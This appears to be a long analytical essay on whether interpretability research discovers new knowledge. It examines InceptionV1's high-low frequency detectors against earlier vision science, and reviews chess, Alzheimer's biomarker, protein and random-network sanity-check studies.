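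Their method places a small disc on the picture, cuts the disc in half at some angle and measures how much the halves differ. To describe texture, it applies 13 small filters, 12 of which have a preferred angle, to every pixel. It then sorts the resulting sets of 13 numbers into a few dozen clusters, called textons, and labels each pixel with its nearest texton. A texton may represent, for example, a strong step in brightness or a faint bar.

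For each half of the disc, the method counts what share of the pixels has each label. If *g*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the shares of texton *i* in the two halves, the difference is:

χ² = ½ × Σ (*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² / (*g*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ)

Suppose there are only two textons, one for strong detail and one for nearly flat areas. If the left half is 80% detailed and 20% flat, and the right half is the reverse, the difference is ½ × (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36. The difference ranges from 0 for identical halves to 1 for halves with no texton in common. The method repeats this at eight angles. A boundary between a sharp bird and a blurred hedge should score highly, because blur replaces strong local detail with weak responses.

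Martin and colleagues compared brightness and colour in the two halves in a similar way. They then trained a classifier to combine the three measurements, using 200 photographs in which several people had marked the boundaries. A simple weighted sum worked about as well as much more complicated classifiers. With the measurements on a common scale, the weights were 0.31 for brightness, 0.53 for colour and 0.44 for texture. The combined detector clearly outperformed earlier ones, mainly because of how it handled texture.

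Sixteen years before Olah's group described the boundary detectors in mixed3b, engineers had built a close precedent that also combined several cues. Landy and Graham describe how people similarly combine cues. When texture and other cues put an edge in slightly different places, people see it at a position in between, and they give more weight to the more reliable texture cues.

### How the learned circuit compares

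The high-low frequency detector resembles both earlier designs, but it is not a copy of either:

| | High-low frequency detector | Filter-rectify-filter model | Half-disc texture comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Three layers of learned filters | Small filters, often for one frequency and angle | 13 small filters |
| What prevents cancellation | ReLU | Dropping signs, squaring or similar | Counting textons |
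| How it compares the sides | Opposite weights on each side | A larger second filter | Difference between two sets of counts |
| Does swapping the sides change the output? | Yes | Depends on the version | No |
| How it summarizes texture | Two general groups, fine and coarse | Often a separate channel for each filter | A few dozen textons |
| Source of the numbers | Training on object labels | Mostly the researchers | Researchers, plus textons and weights learned from photographs |

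The filter-rectify-filter model is the closer match. The early layers of InceptionV1 filter the image, ReLU rectifies the outputs, and the weights of mixed3a act as the larger second filter. Some second-layer neurons respond to an edge whichever side is dark, which is the counterpart to dropping minus signs.

The detector resembles the filter-rectify-filter model more than the half-disc method in how it handles polarity. In the earlier row of pixels, swapping the two sides changes the model's output from 2 to −2, and a ReLU after the second filter would turn the model into a detector for one polarity. Swapping the sides doesn't change the output of the half-disc formula, so the formula behaves more like a boundary detector in mixed3b.

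The use of two general frequency groups is more distinctive. A model with only a fine-texture channel can easily confuse a change in frequency with a change in contrast. In the simplified detector from the discussion of the weights, the weights from the HF-factor add up to 4 on the left and −4 on the right. If the HF-factor's output is proportional to contrast, strong fine texture on the left contributes 4 and the same texture at a fifth of the contrast on the right contributes −0.8, for a total of 3.2. A smooth right side would give 4, so with the HF-factor alone, this change in contrast produces 80% of the response to a real change in frequency.

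The LF-factor adds 4 when the right side is smooth, but nothing when it contains faint fine texture. The response to the change in contrast is then 3.2 out of 8, or 40%. Subtracting one group from the other halves the confusion in this example. Perhaps training favoured two groups for this reason, but nobody appears to have tested that.

Even pooling many filters into one general signal has a precedent. Landy and Graham mention that "second-order" is also used more broadly for a neuron that combines inputs with different preferred angles or frequencies. None of the earlier work described here sets out the exact circuit that Schubert's group found, but a modeller could have reached it by modestly changing a standard design.

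The feature was not new as a visual computation. By 1985 researchers had proposed separating textures by frequency and finding edges where local scale changes, and Weisstein had predicted that the finer side would look like the object. A vision scientist who knew this work could reasonably have guessed in 2019 that a classifier would learn something similar, especially since a convolutional network alternates filters and rectification. There seems to be no record of anyone making that guess.

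### Earlier learned neurons

It is harder to establish that nobody had described such a neuron in a trained network before 2020. AlexNet, from 2012, has similar neurons in its second layer. Many people had looked at pictures of what its neurons respond to, so someone may well have seen a high-low frequency detector without recognizing or naming it.

Researchers had also deliberately trained networks to detect second-order edges. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* (2019) describes a way to learn the second-stage filters of a filter-rectify-filter model from people's judgements about boundaries, which in its main task were changes in contrast. The paper suggests that a model for natural scenes might need several kinds of second-stage filter, each sensitive to a different combination of features.

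That work shows that the idea of a learned texture-edge detector predates the Circuits project. But the researchers built the filter-rectify-filter structure into the network and trained it on the boundaries they wanted it to find, while InceptionV1 learned its detectors by training on object labels. Olah's group was probably the first to describe a high-low frequency detector that formed this way. That is the best-supported claim to novelty beyond the group's own surprise, although other fields already knew about the visual cue.

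## Later tests of whether people can learn something new from a model

Vision scientists already knew the cue that high-low frequency detectors respond to, so they could learn little from the neurons. A better test would extract from a network something experts do not know, then check it on people or data not used to find it. Researchers have since tried this in chess, medicine and biology. Others have applied similar methods to networks with random weights to see how often convincing patterns appear when the network has learned nothing.

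### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although it had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not.

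AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from the same search. They then looked for a small set of weights that made the weighted sum of one layer's outputs higher at every step of the preferred continuation than at the matching step of the worse one. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, whether or not anyone had a word for it. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move.

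A candidate concept also had to be teachable to another program. The researchers picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

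To measure novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own. They extracted the main patterns in each set and tried to rebuild each concept's weights *v* from the first *k* patterns:

novelty = ‖*v* − best match from *k* human patterns‖² − ‖*v* − best match from *k* AlphaZero patterns‖²

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better match for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates. This measure does not depend on what the researchers knew, unlike the surprise of Olah's group. But it compares concepts only with games grandmasters have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that strong players know but seldom get to use could pass as new.

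#### The players' scores

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
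|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is less than three standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence of improvement, though much weaker than the published figure suggests.

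The cause of the improvement is harder to determine because the researchers describe no comparison group of players. They assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second round should not have been systematically easier. But after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange moves, a player might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that world champions already look for unusual ideas.

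The human experiment lacked a control that the experiment on the earlier version of AlphaZero had. For grandmasters, the equivalent would be a second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. If that group improved just as much, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues fairly call their result a proof of concept.

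#### Learning an idea without a name for it

One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two on a concept that the researchers could describe only roughly. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

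Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so if anything is new, it is when to combine them. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not capture the whole concept, and the players learned from examples rather than definitions.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give another reason to look for unfamiliar ideas deep in a chess network. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect. The drop in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, but a teaching experiment can at least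 show that people learned something.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which reports a surprising finding in a medical model and a test of that finding on new patients. The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters. The company Prima Mente trained it on human DNA and records of methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which affects how cells use their genes.

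Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The blood samples came from 81 people, about half of them patients. Earlier studies had linked the disease to methylation, so Goodfire's researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on that. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

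The researchers then left Pleiades aside and built a simple statistical model from fragment lengths alone. They calculated seven measures of length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently across resamplings of the data. They tested this model on 25 people from a separate study, and did the same with models built from features that earlier researchers had proposed:

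| Information used | Score on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5. The length model probably does better than guessing, but its interval overlaps widely with those of the other two, so 25 people are too few to show that length is the better marker.

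Goodfire points out that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease. The separate study makes this less likely because its samples came from another source, but both sets could share a difference in how clinics handle patients' blood. The final model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect degenerative brain disease in general.

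Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but Goodfire claims that nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's and that Pleiades gave the company a reason to try it first. To show that looking inside the model was necessary, Goodfire would need to compare this hint with others, such as a list of candidates from cancer specialists who had never seen Pleiades. Even so, this is a stronger test than anyone has made of the high-low frequency detectors, because the finding led to a prediction that the new patients' data could have contradicted.

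### Proteins and genomes

Biological databases provide an easier outside check. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reviews a study in which Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to a protein model. One feature fired on the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in certain enzymes. It also fired strongly on a protein that the Swiss-Prot database did not list as having the pattern. Simon and Zou confirmed from the protein's structure and other databases that the pattern was there. They found several such omissions.

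This evidence is good because the people who compiled the other databases knew nothing about the feature. But biologists learned only a fact about one protein. They already knew about the Nudix box, so the feature led to a new example of a familiar concept.

Features that nobody can name are closer to the evidence a sceptic would want. In another study covered by Anthropic's review, Adams and colleagues found features that help predict how well Chinese hamster cells, which drug makers use to manufacture proteins, will produce a given protein. Some of these features had no clear biological meaning. They might reflect an unknown mechanism or a quirk of the data, and only laboratory experiments could show which.

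Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that fires on viral DNA that has become part of bacterial genomes. The feature also fires on CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences. Its response to these arrays depends on the repeats, although the viral fragments seem the obvious explanation. The feature still fired when researchers scrambled the fragments, but it stopped when they scrambled the repeats.

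The experiment supports only the claim that the feature depends on the repeats within these arrays, which is narrower than Anthropic's conclusion that the model has learned how viruses and bacterial immunity are related. The feature also fired on regions that nobody had labelled as viral but that turned out to contain genes typical of viruses. This is better evidence that the feature can help biologists.

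### Surprises in a newer vision model

Researchers have also found unexpected features in newer vision models, but these findings have had less outside checking. Besides the depth cues described earlier, Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that they named "Elsewhere", which fire everywhere in a picture except on the object to be classified. In a photograph of a rabbit, such a feature might fire on the grass, the fence and the sky.

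Fel and colleagues found these features by measuring which of their 32,000 features contributed most to a simple classifier added on top of DINOv2. The classifier only computes weighted sums, so a feature's average contribution is its average activity multiplied by its weight. The researchers suggest that the network uses a kind of learned negation, although one would expect the most useful features to fire on the rabbit.

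This is a surprise about how a network organizes information, as were the separate pathways for left- and right-facing dogs in InceptionV1. It could give vision scientists an idea to test, but Fel and colleagues do not report testing it on people or animals. Other findings in their study fit expectations. The features most useful for outlining objects detect borders, and the depth cues match ones vision scientists already knew.

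Ordinary sparse autoencoders can produce different features when trained twice on the same network, so a surprising feature that appears in only one run may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. To reduce this instability, Fel and colleagues required every feature to be a weighted average of the network's activity on real pictures.

### Convincing patterns in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find meaningful features only in networks that have learned something. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made versions with random numbers in place of the trained weights, and trained autoencoders on both versions.

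To score the features, they had a language model read passages that made a feature fire and write a description of it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that made the feature fire. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the method does not give every feature a high score.

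A random network can score well because it still treats the same word in a similar way each time. A feature that fires on "river", for example, is easy to describe accurately, even though the network didn't have to learn anything to have it. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words made each feature fire. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, but in random networks they did not. They stress that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained networks, even though the usual scores don't show it.

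Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version's features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and worked about as well for making targeted changes to the model's answers.

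The directions in this version can be less random than "close to random" suggests. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which leaves room for a lot of learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder accounted for only 58% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with 85% for an ordinary one, and targeted changes worked less well. But fully random directions did as well as learned ones when the task was to find a single feature that tracked a given topic. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any topic by luck.

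The same researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth type recovered 43%. These results make autoencoders less promising for finding unfamiliar concepts, because a feature nobody has noticed may well be rare.

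*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a formal test. The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because its authors deliberately left out a statistical correction. Researchers choose a number *T* that measures how well an explanation fits, apply their method to the real network and to *B* randomized ones, and calculate:

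*p* = (1 + number of randomized networks with *T* at least as high as the real one) / (1 + *B*)

With 99 randomized networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/100. A low *p* means a randomized network would rarely produce an explanation that fits so well.

### Applying these tests to the high-low frequency detectors

Nobody appears to have run such a test on InceptionV1's detectors. The obvious test would use the rotating two-frequency patterns to count the neurons in mixed3a that behave like high-low frequency detectors, both in InceptionV1 and in 99 copies with random weights. Each copy would probably have a few, because random weights often differ between the left and right of a neuron's receptive field. A single such neuron in InceptionV1 is therefore weak evidence that training produced it, but fifteen that together cover all orientations would be much less likely to arise by chance.

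A stricter version would keep the trained weights up to conv2d2 and randomize only mixed3a. Since conv2d2 contains neurons for fine and coarse textures, random combinations of them would produce more detectors by chance. If the trained layer still had many more than the randomized one, training must have arranged the weights in mixed3a to compare the two sides.

Another comparison would use the share of the detectors' weights that the two factors capture, but Schubert and colleagues did not report it. Random matrix theory implies that if the weights were random and passed through a bottleneck of the same size, two factors could capture at most about 15% of their total squared size. A real figure of 60%, for example, would be hard to explain by chance. There would also be no reason to expect a random network to produce boundary detectors that add up detectors of opposite polarity.

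The detectors are thus less exposed to this criticism than features supported only by a good description. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that work on single neurons relied too much on intuition, and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into falsifiable hypotheses. The article on the detectors, published three months later, largely met this standard, since either the tuning curves or the weights could have contradicted the name. But if random networks had just as many of these neurons, the claim that InceptionV1 learned the feature would be in doubt, even though the name would still be accurate.

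None of this would show that people gained anything from the discovery of high-low frequency detectors. Schubert and colleagues explained the neurons' use after finding them, and nobody measured what vision scientists knew or could do before and after reading the article. The design of the chess study would not work well here, because people already use the same visual cue without being taught.

The approach in the Alzheimer's study is more promising because it turns a finding into a prediction about new data. For example, high-low frequency detectors have a separate signal for coarse texture, which should help them distinguish a change in frequency from a change in contrast. If human vision works the same way, people should confuse the two less often than a model with only a fine-texture signal predicts. Psychologists could test this by showing people artificial patterns on a screen, without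 using the network.

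## Does this show discovery rather than confirmation?

The researchers who found the high-low frequency detectors made only modest claims for them. In a parenthesis, Olah and colleagues mentioned a hope that understanding models will teach people better abstractions for thinking about the world. They called the detectors "perhaps" a small success of this kind, "a natural, useful visual feature that we didn't anticipate in advance". *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not mention this hope and concludes only that circuit analysis can make sense of "at least somewhat unintuitive features".

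One well-studied example is enough to support the 2021 conclusion. The 2020 remark needs more, because people must have come away with a better way of thinking about vision. Neither text spells out the stronger argument that interpretability can discover what a model knows, but it would go like this:

1. Nobody had the feature on a list of things to look for.
2. The researchers' methods did not create it.
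3. The network really computes the feature and uses it.
4. The feature tells people something about vision.

If all four statements are true, this case is a counterexample to the claim that interpretability only ever confirms what researchers expect, though one case can't show that such discoveries are common.

### Lists of expected features

The group's surprise is credible, but it did not begin by publishing a list of the features it expected. Anyone about to examine a new network could publish such a list for each layer and ask vision scientists to add to it. Outsiders could then check which of the features found were unexpected.

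One relevant list of 1,197 visual concepts existed before 2020, in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the automatic labelling method that matched a whisker neuron to "cat". The list covered scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, but had no category for a change from one texture to another. However, it came from existing collections of labelled pictures and wasn't meant to forecast what networks learn. It also had no category for the direction of an edge, although everyone expected edge detectors, so a feature's absence from the list doesn't show that the feature was unexpected.

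### Methods that need the name first

Network Dissection treats each neuron as if its job were to outline one of the listed concepts. It uses pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, and it keeps the places where the neuron's output is in its top 0.5%. It then calculates a score called intersection over union:

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

Here *M* is the set of pixels where the neuron is strongly active and *L* is the set marked with the concept. The numerator counts the pixels in both sets and the denominator counts the pixels in either, each added up over many pictures. The neuron gets the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass it if they share only 8 pixels (8/192 is about 0.042).

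Suppose a picture contains a bird 100 pixels square against a smooth sky, and a neuron that detects fine texture to the left of smooth texture fires along the bird's right-hand edge. The active strip is 100 pixels tall and 20 wide, half on the bird and half on the sky. It shares 1,000 pixels with the bird, and the two regions together cover 11,000, so the score for "bird" is 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09. The method would not show that the neuron compares textures. It could label the neuron a bird detector if most of its strong responses came from birds, and would give it no label if they came from many kinds of object, because every score would then be low.

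Even a longer list made in the same way would have given all fifteen detectors the same name, because Bau and colleagues dropped words such as "left" and "top" from their labels.

A score of 0.09 is respectable for this method. A results page from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, lists labels for 110 of the 384 neurons in a middle layer of another network. Seven of those 110 are labeled "grass" detectors, with scores from 0.04 to 0.12.

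Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that their data lacks. They also asked people to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained on pictures of places. Among neurons that people could interpret, the raters accepted the method's label for 37% in the lowest layer and 71% in the highest. They accepted labels written by other people for 82% and 91%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method chose "crosswalk" for a neuron that people described as detecting horizontal lines, and "chequered" for one that people thought detected windows.

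*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) gives the user more freedom. The user defines a concept by choosing example pictures, and the method finds a direction in a layer's activity that represents it, called a concept activation vector. It then measures how sensitive a prediction is to a small step in that direction. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. In 2018, someone could have used 30 photographs of sharp objects to the left of blurred backgrounds to test whether InceptionV1's "hummingbird" output was sensitive to that contrast. The 2021 article did not test a link to the network's output. However, the method could have tested this contrast only if someone had already thought to collect those photographs.

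According to *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025), newer labelling methods replace the hand-marked pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The user can supply any list of phrases, but the list must include one like "fine texture beside a smooth area" for the method to label a high-low frequency detector correctly. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead extracts features first, using a sparse autoencoder and no labels, and then looks for the best name for each in a large vocabulary. A feature with no good name in the vocabulary would still appear in the results, but with a poor label.

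Olah's group looked at every neuron's images and weights and could describe them in any words it liked. This freedom let the group start out confused by the detectors and then arrive at a description that was not on any list. However, nothing in the procedure determines whether a description is right. Leavitt and Morcos warned that looking at pictures can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already believe. They advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

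The best protection against artifacts is to follow open-ended inspection with a test that could fail. The group ran such a test with artificial patterns, and the result is the main reason to believe that the group's methods did not create the feature. A comparison with random networks would still help show that training created it.

### Unknown to whom?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction between two uses of sparse autoencoders. In one, researchers start with a known concept and want to detect it or use it to change a model's behaviour. Results for this use have been disappointing. In a comparison on 113 text-classification tasks, for example, classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's activity directly.

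In the other use, researchers are trying to find out which concept the model uses. One study asked how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The model's first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the features. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good for questions like this because they produce a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to specify in advance.

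Their definition of "unknown" is weaker than it sounds. A concept can be familiar and still count as unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. The high-low frequency detectors clearly qualify, because nobody in the group could have named this feature as part of the answer to "What does mixed3a detect?" It doesn't matter that vision scientists already knew the cue.

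By this definition, the group made a discovery about InceptionV1. A discovery about vision has to pass a further check, described by Peng and colleagues. Once researchers have named a concept, they can look for it directly in the data, without the model. Here, they would measure how often the fineness of detail changes at object boundaries in photographs. Martin and colleagues did something close to this in 2004, so the cue passes the check, but they did it before the group discovered the neurons.

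The fourth statement in the argument is therefore the weakest. People outside the group learned little about the cue itself. The circuit, with its two general texture signals, is more original and gives psychologists and neuroscientists an idea to test.

### What it means for a network to know something

The word "knows" can stand for at least three different claims about InceptionV1:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
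|---|---|---|
| The network's activity contains information about changes in frequency | A probe that can read it, compared with a probe on a random network | Good, from the neurons' own responses |
| The network uses that information to classify pictures | A change in its answers when researchers alter the neurons | Large weights to boundary detectors, but no such experiment |
| The network has captured a regularity of the world | Evidence of use, and evidence that the regularity is real | The regularity is real, but use is unconfirmed |

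The claim about information is easy to satisfy because a photograph's pixels already contain all the information about its spatial frequency. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a simple probe on the activity of a language model with random weights could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The paper treats it as a distinct kind of error to cite a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. The evidence for the detectors avoids this error because researchers found the specific neurons and traced how earlier neurons produce their response.

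It is harder to establish that the network uses these features. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes Network Dissection and optimized images because neither shows whether removing a neuron would affect how the network handles the concept. Leavitt and Morcos give reasons not to assume that it would. When researchers removed a neuron that tracked sentiment in a language model, the model could still judge sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos themselves trained image classifiers to have fewer neurons that respond selectively to particular categories. This mostly did not hurt the networks' performance, and some improved. Those neurons were selective for categories rather than textures, so the result only gives reason for caution about the features discussed here.

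Leavitt and Morcos rank hypotheses about such neurons by how easily a test could refute them. A weak hypothesis predicts only that selective neurons exist. A better one predicts that accuracy falls when researchers remove them. A strong one predicts where accuracy falls and by how much. For example, removing curve neurons should reduce accuracy mostly on pictures of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strong hypothesis also includes an alternative to test against, which is that the network relies on a pattern spread over many neurons. If so, removing that pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

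The work on high-low frequency detectors goes well beyond the weak hypothesis, because it explains how the neurons work and where their output goes, but it does not test either of the other hypotheses. A strong test would compare the damage from removing the fifteen neurons with the damage from removing the HF-factor and LF-factor in the previous layer. Finding no effect would be hard to interpret, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same result, so one can compensate for the loss of another.

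Even if an experiment confirmed that the network uses the detectors, the boundary detectors' weights support only the weaker rule that a change in fineness often marks a boundary. Anyone who learned from the 2020 essay that the blurred side is usually the background was learning what Olah and colleagues knew about cameras, not something they had found in InceptionV1.

### Nameable features and old words

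One well-tested case is enough for the argument here, and selective reporting cannot make such a case false. A sceptic can still fairly object to the catalogue as a whole, because the group may have written up only the features it could name.

The features people can name also depend on who is looking. *Glyph* (2026), a study of medical data, reports that 52.5% of the concepts it examined from an image model were broadly interpretable from radiologists' written reports. Many of the others made sense to radiologists who looked at the images. Some of InceptionV1's unnamed neurons might make sense to a photographer or a texture researcher.

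The group also described what it found entirely in standard terms from vision science, such as "orientation", "spatial frequency" and "boundary", so perhaps it only translated something strange into something familiar. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is a general danger. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, so they recommend inventing new words for those of machines. If researchers call something a "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably differs in ways they have yet to find.

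The detectors show a mild form of this problem. The "HF-factor" responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which a reader would not guess from its name alone.

Hewitt and colleagues also consider the opposing view that existing words are enough because a long description can express any concept. They reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. For example, nobody could coin "houseboat" without the word "house". Their reply has little force here, because a short phrase describes the detectors and lets us correctly predict which patterns make them fire. Existing words can also state new facts, as "whales are mammals" did for people who thought whales were fish.

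### A simple story told afterwards

Olah and colleagues first found the detectors confusing and later, "in retrospect", simple. People easily find simple stories for things they have already seen, so that sense of simplicity is weak evidence.

Hindsight affects some parts of the account more than others. The description of what makes the neurons fire is fairly safe, because the tuning curves could have contradicted it. The explanation of where the orientation comes from is a little less safe. The 2021 article sets out two possibilities and uses the weights to choose between them, but it does not record whether the researchers had both in mind before they looked. Similar factors also turned up in three other networks, which would be less likely if the explanation had been made to fit only the first. The camera-focus explanation is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because it came after the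 discovery and nobody has tested it.

Hindsight can also mislead sceptics, because people who know an answer tend to overestimate how easily they could have predicted it. It is now as hard to verify that any vision scientist would have guessed the feature as that nobody would have.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise the deeper problem that competing explanations can all pass every test. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to check every possible circuit.

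Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if an output of 1 or more counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Both readings fit everything the neuron does. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five.

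The high-low frequency detectors have at least one ambiguity of this kind, because a single factor with positive and negative values could describe their weights about as well as two opposite factors. Under either description, the neurons compare how fine the detail is on two sides, so the ambiguity doesn't undermine the discovery.

There are other reasons to think that InceptionV1 is less ambiguous than the XOR network. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so many explanations can fit them all. Schubert and colleagues tested the detectors on many angles and frequency ratios, and a rival account would have to match those responses as well as the photographs and the weights. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation is more trustworthy when it meets several different criteria. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on more tasks at once. That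 effect levelled off after four tasks, though, so it is hard to say what it would be with a thousand categories.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rival circuits can be less different than they look. The researchers used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits from five language models that were copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits differed with how common the words were. Yet in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance, and swapping internal activity between common and rare words made no important difference. As a control, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

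On this evidence, many of the rivals may describe the same computation in different ways. However, the result comes mainly from one simple task, and it is more about which connections belong to a circuit than what the circuit means. It therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity between AND and OR.

### From unexpected features to foreign ones

The detectors are weak evidence about whether people could recognize a concept that is foreign to them. They sit in the fourth layer, only a few layers from the pixels, where a network deals with the same edges and textures as any other visual system, so this is where people and networks are most likely to share concepts. Hewitt and colleagues give a harder example from the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo astonished expert players with a move in a game it went on to win, and according to Hewitt and colleagues, people have yet to understand the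 general idea behind that move.

They expect more such cases as machines outperform people. Others expect machine concepts to become more like human ones as models grow. Finding one neuron that people could describe in a phrase does not help decide between these views. The best defense of the detectors is that the 2021 article claimed success only with "somewhat unintuitive" features, and that later work in chess and biology has begun to test stranger ones.

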